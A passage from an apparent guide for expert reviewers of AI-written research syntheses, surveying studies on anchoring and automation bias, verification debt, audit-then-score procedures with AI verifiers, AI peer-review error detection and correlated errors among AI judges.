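Warnings help only a little. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment with a task similar to reviewing a synthesis. Researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.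 Some said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics. Others said they checked less often because of the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a real deadline.

In other experiments, warnings had no measurable effect on what people did:

- Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. All the students then solved puzzles with its advice, which was wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text didn't reduce that.
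- In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which reports two experiments with 1,223 people, a warning about AI lowered general trust in AI-generated information. It didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article on the readers' reasoning.
- *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings barely changed medical students' diagnoses. Those students gave the AI's advice little weight to begin with, so the warnings may have had little left to change.

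None of these groups were expert reviewers, who have more knowledge and more to lose. Still, an editor who wants a synthesis checked should probably allow time and ask for a record of the checks instead of adding another reminder that AI makes mistakes. Feedback and money may help too. Scientific American also describes a Wharton School experiment in which feedback on each item and cash for correct answers reduced, but did not eliminate, people's deference to faulty AI.

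### Keeping track of unchecked claims

A reviewer who checks 40 of 200 claims leaves 160 unchecked claims that other people may use. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term *verification debt* for the checking that somebody still has to do before anyone can rely on a claim. An unchecked claim may well be true, but the debt begins when someone bases another claim or a decision on it.

Suppose the reviewer doesn't check a claim that later school starts reduce absence. The claim does no harm as long as it stays in her notes, marked as provisional. But if a school district uses it to estimate savings, and a second report cites those savings, anyone who later finds the mistake has to trace and correct everything based on it. By then, people may also be so used to the claim that they think they understand the evidence for it.

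Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a shared map of a project's claims, sources, assumptions and tests that records where each came from, who has checked it and what depends on it. At each *decision gate*, a point where the project is about to rely on some of these claims, a named person either has them checked or explicitly accepts the risk. The proposal comes from a commentary and has no data on whether it works. Keeping the map up to date would also use some of the time needed for checking. AI agents could draft the map, but a person would have to confirm it.

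For a single synthesis, adding a column to the list of claims would mostly be enough. In it, the reviewer could mark each claim as verified, unverified or accepted without checking, then send the list out with the text. Readers would then know that her approval covers 40 claims, and could check any of the other 160 before relying on it.

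## Keeping the draft from shaping the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who has time to check only 40 of 200 claims has to rely on her sense of what is plausible for the rest, and she usually forms that sense while reading the draft. She may accept a figure because it is the only one she has seen, or miss a gap because the text seems complete. Two known biases, anchoring and automation bias, could cause such mistakes. Researchers have measured both in experts who work with AI, but mostly in radiologists, pathologists and teachers, so much of the evidence below comes from outside research synthesis.

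### Two biases and how they differ

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards the first answer they see, even when that answer is wrong. The answer can come from a person, a machine or chance. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that an irrelevant number shifts people's estimates towards it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common way to measure the pull, called the weight of advice:

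w = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here, I is the initial estimate, A is the advice, and F is the final estimate. Suppose a reviewer expects later school start times to raise grades by a tenth of a grade, and the draft puts the gain at half a grade. If she settles on three tenths, the weight w is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the draft, and a weight of 1 would mean she had adopted its figure.

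A reviewer can sensibly split the difference between her own estimate and the draft's if the draft is about as reliable as she is and draws on different information. She makes a mistake if she moves just as far towards a bad figure as towards a good one.

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's wrong output (a commission error) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an omission error). "Omission" here refers to the person's failure to notice the problem, not to missing content in a text.

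Anchoring and automation bias overlap when the first answer a reviewer sees is a machine's wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias. Either bias can also occur alone. A colleague's wrong guess can anchor a reviewer without a machine being involved, and a reviewer who skips the references because the tool has supposedly verified them shows automation bias even though no earlier answer has anchored her.

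The paragraph on school start times could mislead its reviewer in three ways. She might accept the gain of half a grade, or something close to it, without opening the source. She might also adopt the paragraph's framing of start times as a question about grades, and check the evidence on grades carefully without asking whether sleep or family schedules matter more. And she might not think of pupils with afternoon jobs, because the text doesn't mention them and she takes the missing caveat as a sign that the tool found no problem.

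Memory experiments give some reason to expect this last effect. People who see part of a list often recall fewer of the remaining items than people who see none of it, and a draft is a partial list of what matters on a topic. But recalling words is very different from reviewing a literature, and the experiments on experts and AI have mostly tested whether experts accept a single wrong answer.

### Wrong scores and wrong mammogram categories

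An experiment can separate deference to machines from ordinary anchoring by attributing the same wrong answer to either a person or a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, along with a list showing which were correct and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too generous in the other, where the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2. A randomly assigned label attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI system.

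The teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, which is 14% larger. The published figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, in which the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too generous, the average gap was about 1.9 points under the human label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

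The AI label therefore made a modest difference, and only for harsh scores. The gap under either label is more striking, since the teachers had the correct answers while grading. Anchoring on the suggested 5 may explain much of the gap, but some teachers might have given a weak student more than 2 points anyway, and no group graded the exercise without a suggested score.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label mainly to trust in the AI's competence. That explanation is doubtful, because the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. They also gave these ratings after choosing a score, so the ratings may partly be a justification of that choice.

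The largest effect comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The very experienced group had only five members, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

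Every reading came with a suggestion, so these figures don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been without one. Correct suggestions probably raised accuracy, which would explain part of the gap. If very experienced radiologists would have classified 65% of the images correctly on their own, for instance, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points rather than 37. Even so, the drop to 20% among the inexperienced readers is hard to explain unless many of them followed the wrong suggestions.

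### Experts who had already given an answer

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The estimates came from a real system and included its actual mistakes. In each round, the experts had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

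The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments (7%), an expert who had initially been right switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the right side. The study had no group that repeated the task unaided, so we can't tell how many of those 38 switches would have happened anyway. Estimates made by eye are imprecise, so a second look could easily move a borderline case across the threshold.

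Time pressure didn't change the number of wrong switches, which was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 widely scattered cases, so chance could easily account for the difference.

The evidence on anchoring uses all 560 assessments and is firmer. In a regression of the experts' final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. However, the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, though not as far. A mostly good draft could therefore also sway a reviewer towards its bad claims.

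The experts in Dong, Lin and Lee's *EduPanel* (2026) changed their scores much less. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten criteria without seeing its scores. They then saw each AI score with its rationale, said how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. The raters knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

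The analysis covers 26 planted errors. The raters disagreed with the planted score in 44% of cases, and with correct AI scores in 10%. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted AI score and in 17% of cases with a correct one.

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. A rater who has already given a fair score should keep it after seeing a wrong one, so the low revision rate is good news here, not a failure to act. At least 79% of the ratings did not change after the raters saw a planted error. The raters failed to object to more than half of the planted scores, but most of those scores had no effect on the ratings they had already written down.

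Their stubbornness also had a drawback. One video on cell division placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, and all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The AI flagged the mistake, but an expert who never lets a machine's comment change her mind would still accept the explanation.

### Experts who resist AI advice

Several studies found little or no automation bias, and some found that experts pay too little attention to AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. In cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.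 With 30 ratings per group, a small effect on the most experienced readers could have gone unnoticed, but an effect as large as the one in mammography would probably have been noticed.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did not perform better with them. The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's as independent when the two overlapped. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a synthesis by counting the tool's agreement with her as separate evidence when both have relied on the same well-known review article.

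*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial that is closer to work with text. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 92%. Many doctors with access evidently didn't adopt its answers, though they would have scored higher if they had. Sánchez also judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limits, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

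Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI's influence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's forecast from before that month with its forecast from February 2023 or later. The forecasts moved towards the answers of three language models, but they also moved towards the truth. After correcting for that, Spiro found that the models' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant.

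This null result is weak evidence that forecasters are immune. Spiro points out that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the site publishes a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would hardly shift. The three models came out after the forecasts from early 2023, so those forecasters could not have consulted them, and nobody recorded who had consulted any model.

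### Why the effects range from small to large

Reported rates of automation bias vary partly because researchers calculate them differently. Suppose experts assess 100 cases and the AI is wrong in 20. The experts would have been right in 14 of those 20 on their own, but they switch to the AI's answer in seven. The rate of automation bias is then 7% of all 100 cases, 35% of the 20 with wrong advice, or 50% of the 14 the experts would have got right. The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the mammography results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the resident might have made the same mistake alone.

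The tasks differ too. Adjacent categories on a mammogram scale can be hard to tell apart, so a reader who is unsure has good reason to follow a suggestion. The raters in *EduPanel* caught larger errors more often, which fits this explanation. But an easy check isn't complete protection, since the teachers in the grading experiment were still influenced even though they could have worked out the fair score by counting. In a synthesis, a reviewer can easily check a date but can't look up the correct framing. If ambiguity makes reviewers more likely to follow a draft, its framing would influence them most, but none of these studies tested that.

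Trust and error rates may also matter. Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw at least ten correct suggestions before any wrong one. A reviewer who starts with a synthesis's introduction, where the claims are general and mostly right, could build trust in the same way. The pathologists, by contrast, worked with a system whose estimates were visibly off in many images.

Experience protected the readers in both radiology studies, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Experience on its own made no significant difference among the teachers. The AI label affected teachers under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees, but not older teachers or those with only a bachelor's degree. Some of these subgroup estimates overlap, so the differences may not be real. Seniority therefore doesn't reliably protect a reviewer, especially since a senior reviewer of a broad synthesis will be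 a novice in parts of it.

These experiments didn't vary the stakes, so they didn't test whether people defer less when more is at stake, as it would be reasonable to expect. The teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no patient's treatment depended on the mammogram readings. A reviewer whose name will appear on a policy brief has more to lose but may also have less time.

The pathologists and video raters recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's, but the mammogram readers and teachers did not. The effects look smaller where people answered first. That fits the idea that answering first protects judgment, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish it.

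### Writing down an answer first

The most obvious remedy is for the reviewer to write down her expectations before she opens the draft. She can start with the list of essential works and positions she needs for finding omissions. For a synthesis on school start times, she could spend half an hour adding to it her best guess at the effect on grades, with a range; the outcomes and groups of people a good synthesis should cover; and the evidence that would change her mind.

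She should work from the question alone, without the draft's title, headings or summary. She then reads the draft, compares it with her page and checks each difference against the sources. If she changes her mind, she writes down which source persuaded her. If her estimate has moved from a tenth of a grade to three tenths and she has noted no source, the draft has probably anchored her. Huang and colleagues' experts needed 17 to 25 minutes per claim, so she could otherwise use the half hour to check one or two claims.

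Some experimental evidence supports making people think first. Dong and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These features make people engage with a problem before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Sánchez recommends that doctors form hypotheses before consulting an AI, but as part of an untested framework. Both sources concern decisions made with AI advice, so applying them to literature reviews is extrapolation.

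Unless the reviewer records her own estimate before reading the draft, neither she nor anyone else can tell how far the draft has moved her. Recording it doesn't remove the draft's influence, though. The pathologists answered first and still gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own.

Her own page can also anchor her judgment. A reviewer who has just listed the five main positions may dismiss a sixth in the draft as marginal, much as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave too little weight to useful predictions. She should therefore use the page to raise questions about the draft, not to settle them. If the draft contains something she didn't expect, she has to check whether the tool invented it or she didn't know about it.

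### Hiding the label or the conclusions

Hiding that an AI wrote the text would do little. In the grading experiment, removing the AI label could at best have eliminated the extra 0.30 points, leaving the gap of 1.39 that remained under a colleague's name. Revealing the source doesn't help much either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested source labels with 1,601 Americans who read messages about public policies. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved readers' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and that most readers believed the label. These were lay readers of short arguments, and an expert who knows the literature should be harder to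 persuade.

Hiding the draft's conclusions is more promising. An assistant could remove the abstract, summary sentences and section headings, and give the reviewer only the question and the sources. She would read the key sources, write her own conclusion, and then compare it with the draft's. In the example, before reading that "studies agree", she would see that four studies found a gain in grades and four found no change. This should protect her against accepting overstated agreement or adopting the draft's framing, though that too is an extrapolation.

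Withholding the draft can't protect the reviewer against omissions, because the tool chose the sources. It also delays the benefit of anything the draft gets right. Similarly, an earlier verdict can mislead an AI system that is judging another system's work, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that suppressing the changes such a verdict causes can also remove helpful corrections. The reviewer should therefore see the full draft after she has written her own conclusion.

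Explanations, training and confidence scores are gentler alternatives. Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors who had received training in AI. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says people need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail, not just be told that AI can be wrong. Her team is developing such training for teachers and has registered an experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), on whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

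A draft can make a reviewer more confident without making her more accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI, which the study describes as possible passive reassurance. The pathologists were also more confident with AI support, and greater confidence was associated with greater reliance on it. A reviewer who feels more certain after reading a draft should ask herself which source made her more certain.

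### Giving the list to someone else

Often the reviewer has already read the draft, or wrote the prompt and watched the report appear, so any list she makes of what it should cover will be influenced by it. A colleague who gets only the research question can instead list the findings, positions, groups and key works that a good answer should include. Another expert then reads the draft and marks which items on the list are missing. Delphi studies, which collect experts' judgments in rounds, use the same principle when they ask for independent answers first.

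Separating the two jobs seems the best of these remedies for catching omissions, because the person making the list has never seen the draft. Someone outside Lahlou's team, for example, might have brought up the "arenas of development" theory that his colleagues and their AI tools all missed, though nobody tested this.

The question put to the colleague can carry the draft's framing. A colleague asked "Do later start times raise grades?" may well list only points about grades, while one asked "What happens when schools start later?" is more likely to bring up buses, jobs and childcare. It also helps if the colleague comes from a different discipline or country, since two experts with the same training are likely to forget the same things.

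Asking another AI model for the list is cheaper, but the second model may well leave out what the first one did. Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research, though these were older models answering yes-or-no questions. If the reviewer does use a second model, she should give it the question without the draft. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores also bias AI judges, and that an explicit warning didn't reduce the effect in the case it tested.

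Human judgment can share the models' biases. Spiro found that the errors the Metaculus community made across five topics before ChatGPT existed resembled the models' errors, perhaps because the models had learned from what people write. Five topics are too few to be sure, but if the resemblance is real, an independent list will catch omissions specific to the tool, such as paywalled sources, more often than it catches what the whole field tends to neglect.

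A trial on literature reviews could settle much of this. Researchers could ask storm experts to look for the known gaps in the Spanish plume syntheses, with half listing the content they expect before reading and half afterwards. To test how readily reviewers accept stated findings, researchers could adapt the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on students' use of AI writing suggestions. It gave students four sound suggestions and four flawed ones, and compared 65 students who had to justify each decision in writing with 65 who only had to accept or reject. Including sound items could help researchers distinguish better judgment from a general tendency to reject.

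## Using AI verifiers alongside expert reviewers

An AI verifier checks claims against sources and returns a verdict with evidence. Its verdict can sway a reviewer as a draft can, but the verifier can also lead her to a source she missed. In the experiment with hidden claims, experts became far more accurate after weighing verifiers' objections over three rounds.

### How audit-then-score works

Huang and colleagues call this procedure *audit-then-score*. They developed it to build an answer key for testing fact-checking software, but a reviewer could use the audit part on an ordinary draft:

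1. The expert judges each claim alone and records a verdict and a reason.
2. The verifier receives the claim and the report it comes from, searches for evidence, and returns its own verdict.
3. Where the two verdicts differ, the expert compares the verifier's evidence with her own.
4. She changes her verdict only if the verifier's evidence or reasoning is stronger.
5. Another verifier checks the revised verdicts, and the expert again considers only the disputes.

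The first verifier was SmolAgents, a general-purpose search agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The second and third were versions of the researchers' own DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 respectively. DeepFact-Eval searches for relevant documents, summarises them, and looks in each one for details that the summary left out. The experts didn't know how good each verifier was, and were warned in their instructions that both they and the verifier could be wrong.

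| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits involved 790 decisions but took about a third of the experts' time. If a first check took 17 minutes, as estimated earlier, a dispute took about nine minutes in the first audit and five in the later ones. By then the experts knew the reports, and each dispute came with evidence.

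Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a verdict changed only if an AI auditor agreed with the expert. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second audit, a difference of three claims, and lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, a difference of one claim. The extra approval therefore had little effect on accuracy.

### What happened to each hidden claim

Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of the experts' and verifier's verdicts on the 143 hidden claims. They don't say which round it covers, but its totals match the first audit. The counts below follow from their percentages.

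| Expert alone | Verifier | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

On the 104 claims the verifier got right, the experts went from 64 correct verdicts (about 62%) to 96 (92%). On the 39 claims it got wrong, they went from 23 correct verdicts (59%) to 19 (49%) and corrected none of their own errors.

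The experts used their own judgment rather than simply deferring to the verifier. They and the verifier disagreed on 63 claims. The verifier was right on 40 of these, and the experts accepted its objection on 32 (80%). It was wrong on the other 23, and the experts accepted its objection on four (17%). The experts reached 80% accuracy, compared with the 73% they would have reached by adopting all of the verifier's verdicts.

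The 16 claims that both the expert and the verifier got wrong are the most worrying. An audit of disputes can't catch these errors, because the expert would see only that the verifier agreed with her. Later verifiers exposed some of the errors that remained after the first audit, but 13 of the 143 hidden claims still had the wrong verdict at the end.

### Would a second look have been enough?

Some of the improvement may have come from experts simply rechecking their judgments. They had first judged about 40 claims per report, and in the pilot study attention faded over long sessions, so an expert who returned to a doubtful claim might have noticed a mistake without help. Huang and colleagues encouraged experts to reconsider, but they report no control group in which experts rechecked the same claims without a verifier. The verifiers also got better from round to round, so the later gains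 could reflect better evidence, more practice or both.

The experts corrected none of the 16 shared errors, but they probably didn't reconsider those claims, because the procedure sent back only disputes. The uncorrected errors are therefore weak evidence that a second look does nothing.

Even if rereading accounted for most of the benefit, the verifier was useful for identifying which claims to reread. The experts had been wrong on 40 of the 63 disputed claims (63%) but on only 16 of the other 80 (20%). A random selection of 63 claims would have included about 25 of their 56 errors instead of 40.

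Researchers could separate the two effects by returning a random half of the disputed claims with the verifier's evidence and the other half with only a request to check again. Until someone does this, the rise to 90.9% is good evidence for the whole procedure but doesn't show how much of the rise is due to the AI.

Skipping the first step, which took two-thirds of the experts' hours, and checking only what the verifier flags would save time, but nobody tested this. It would also leave the reviewer with no verdicts of her own to compare with the verifier's. In the first audit, the experts' own verdicts exposed 23 of the verifier's 39 mistakes. A reviewer short of time could instead judge the most important claims on her own and let the verifier screen the rest.

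### What AI systems catch on their own

How much a verifier can screen depends on how many unsupported claims it catches and how many supported claims it wrongly rejects. Huang and colleagues tested several verifiers running on GPT-4.1 against their final answer key. By a rough calculation from the published figures, VeriScore, which judges claims from short search snippets, caught between 75% and 80% of the unsupported claims, and DeepFact-Eval caught about the same share. But VeriScore rejected 63% of the supported claims, while DeepFact-Eval rejected only 12%. GPT-Researcher, a deep research tool that the researchers adapted for checking, rejected 1% of the supported claims but caught only about a quarter of the unsupported ones.

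The comparison may favor DeepFact-Eval because the experts accepted some of its proposals during the audits, and these shaped the answer key. However, its advantage over the others is large, and it also did better on the hidden claims, whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance.

DeepFact-Eval cost an estimated $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, or about $42 for the report, but lowered overall accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

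Other studies have tested AI systems on reviewing whole research papers rather than checking a synthesis claim by claim. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 errors, and the worst, a tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together the systems found 93. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

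The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements about preregistration and about whether it reported all its measures and exclusions. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran several analyses and reported the one that worked. Litvak cites an earlier test, AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had the original document for comparison.

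Besides these gaps within a paper, a draft can miss relevant literature altogether. A tool with web access might find some of it by running a new search. But that search can run into the same barriers as the original one, so the reviewer still needs her own list of essential works.

Litvak didn't count false alarms, and the systems wrote many comments. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 on the ten papers and found 71 errors; with reasoning switched off, it wrote 704 and found 66. All the systems together wrote 3,641, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and some surely identified real flaws already in the papers, but a reviewer who combined every system to find 93 errors would still have a lot to read. Litvak also relied on an AI judge to decide which comments matched a planted error, and only spot-checked its decisions.

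Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured false alarms and the catch rate in separate tests. Their checker uses GPT-5 twice, first to find objective mistakes in AI research papers and then to remove false positives. To measure the catch rate, they made three altered copies of each of five papers they had published, adding six new errors to each copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 errors. It did best on mathematical errors, finding 67%, but found only 56% of errors in the text, the kind most similar to errors in a synthesis.

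They then reviewed every flag in 60 published papers where the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. They confirmed 263 of 316 flags, a precision of 83.2%, so about one in six was a false alarm. The researchers were judging their own tool, and its precision might have been lower on papers with fewer flagged mistakes. Still, the result suggests that an AI checker can find errors that authors and referees have missed. For example, the checker found, without a search tool, that one paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it contained about 0.3 million.

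### Mistakes an expert should expect

An expert who uses these tools has to sort the good objections from the bad. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the original human referees and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the supplementary files and code and search the web.

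The scientists judged 82 to 86% of the AI criticisms to be correct, depending on the model. The figure was 92% for the human referee they considered best on each paper and 79% for the one they considered worst. But when the AI criticisms were correct, the scientists rated them as more significant, on average, than those of the best human referee.

The scientists also commented on particular strengths and weaknesses, and the three most common complaints matter for reviewing a synthesis:

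- **Ignorance of a field's norms** (54 comments). GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but explained that such collaborations normally keep them at CERN, the laboratory that ran the experiment.
- **Excessive demands** (46 comments). The AI reviewers asked for work beyond the scope of the paper or treated a small weakness as a serious one.
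- **Reporting something as missing when it was there** (37 comments). Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The paper described the correction over eight lines, with an equation.

A reviewer can settle the last kind of complaint by searching the document. Kim and colleagues attribute such complaints to the limited amount of text a model can process at once, since an agent that has read many files may have to condense its notes and lose details. Judging complaints about norms takes more expertise. Someone new to particle physics might well have told the authors to publish the missing parameters, so handing the verifier's objections to an assistant from another field would be risky.

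The AI reviewers' strengths were mostly in tedious work. The scientists praised them for checking statistical assumptions, noticing contradictions between sections and reading the submitted code. One expert admitted he didn't usually look at code because it takes too long. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

### When the checker repeats the writer's mistake

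Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding human ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, 21% of pairs of comments by two AI reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism, compared with about 3% for two human referees. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the places that a human referee had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

Overlap between reviewers is a problem when they miss the same errors, not when they make the same correct findings. Litvak's results show how often shared misses can occur. If his eleven systems had missed errors independently, each at its own rate, all eleven would have missed a given error about once in 6,500 cases. All eleven actually missed seven in 100. Some errors are hard for every current system, so combining more systems won't reliably catch them.

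Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the problem in ten language models acting as judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here, n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a large panel. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis had ignored the judges' shared errors.

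Choosing a better checker may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same developer, shared a base architecture or were individually more accurate. A more accurate checker therefore makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes are more likely to match those of another accurate model. Using a different type of system doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge at rubric scoring and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the cheaper judges.

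A verifier could miss errors that come from misconceptions it shares with the model that wrote the synthesis, though none of these studies paired a writing model with a checking model. Suppose a verifier normally catches 80% of errors, and a draft contains 20 wrong claims, ten of which come from a misconception that both models picked up in training. If the verifier accepts those ten and catches eight of the others, it catches only 40% of the errors in this draft. A test with errors planted by people would not have revealed this, because people don't choose their errors to match the writing model's misconceptions.

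Searching for evidence helps when only the models have a misconception, but less when the literature contains the same error. For example, a verifier checking the mistaken claim that the Spanish plume is a warm, moist layer would find several published articles that support it.

Having a model check its own work can still be useful. Zyskind's models, for example, rejected most of their own overstated matches in a separate check. For a deeper misconception, a model from another developer is better. The reviewer should give the second model the claim and the sources, but not the first model's reasoning.

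Human experts' errors seem to be more independent of the verifier's. In the first audit, experts were wrong on 56 of the hidden claims and the verifier on 39. Both were wrong on 16, close to the roughly 15 expected if their errors were unrelated. This probably explains much of the procedure's success, since each could correct the other's mistakes. However, the sample is small and the researchers wrote most of the errors in the claims, so experts' and verifiers' mistakes might overlap more on naturally occurring errors.

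Huang and colleagues also let one AI system adjudicate another's verdicts. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited system was alone, and it made little difference whether the stronger system was the auditor. Two AI systems can therefore correct some of each other's mistakes without an expert. But the researchers still plan to bring experts back whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the answer key, because repeated AI audits could gradually shift it towards the systems' own habits. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes they share before relying on their votes.

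### Asking for a table of claims

Some checks don't need a second model. If the writing tool supplies a table listing each claim with its source, an exact quotation and a page number, a short program can look for the quotation on that page. The program doesn't share the model's sources of error, and it returns the same result every time.

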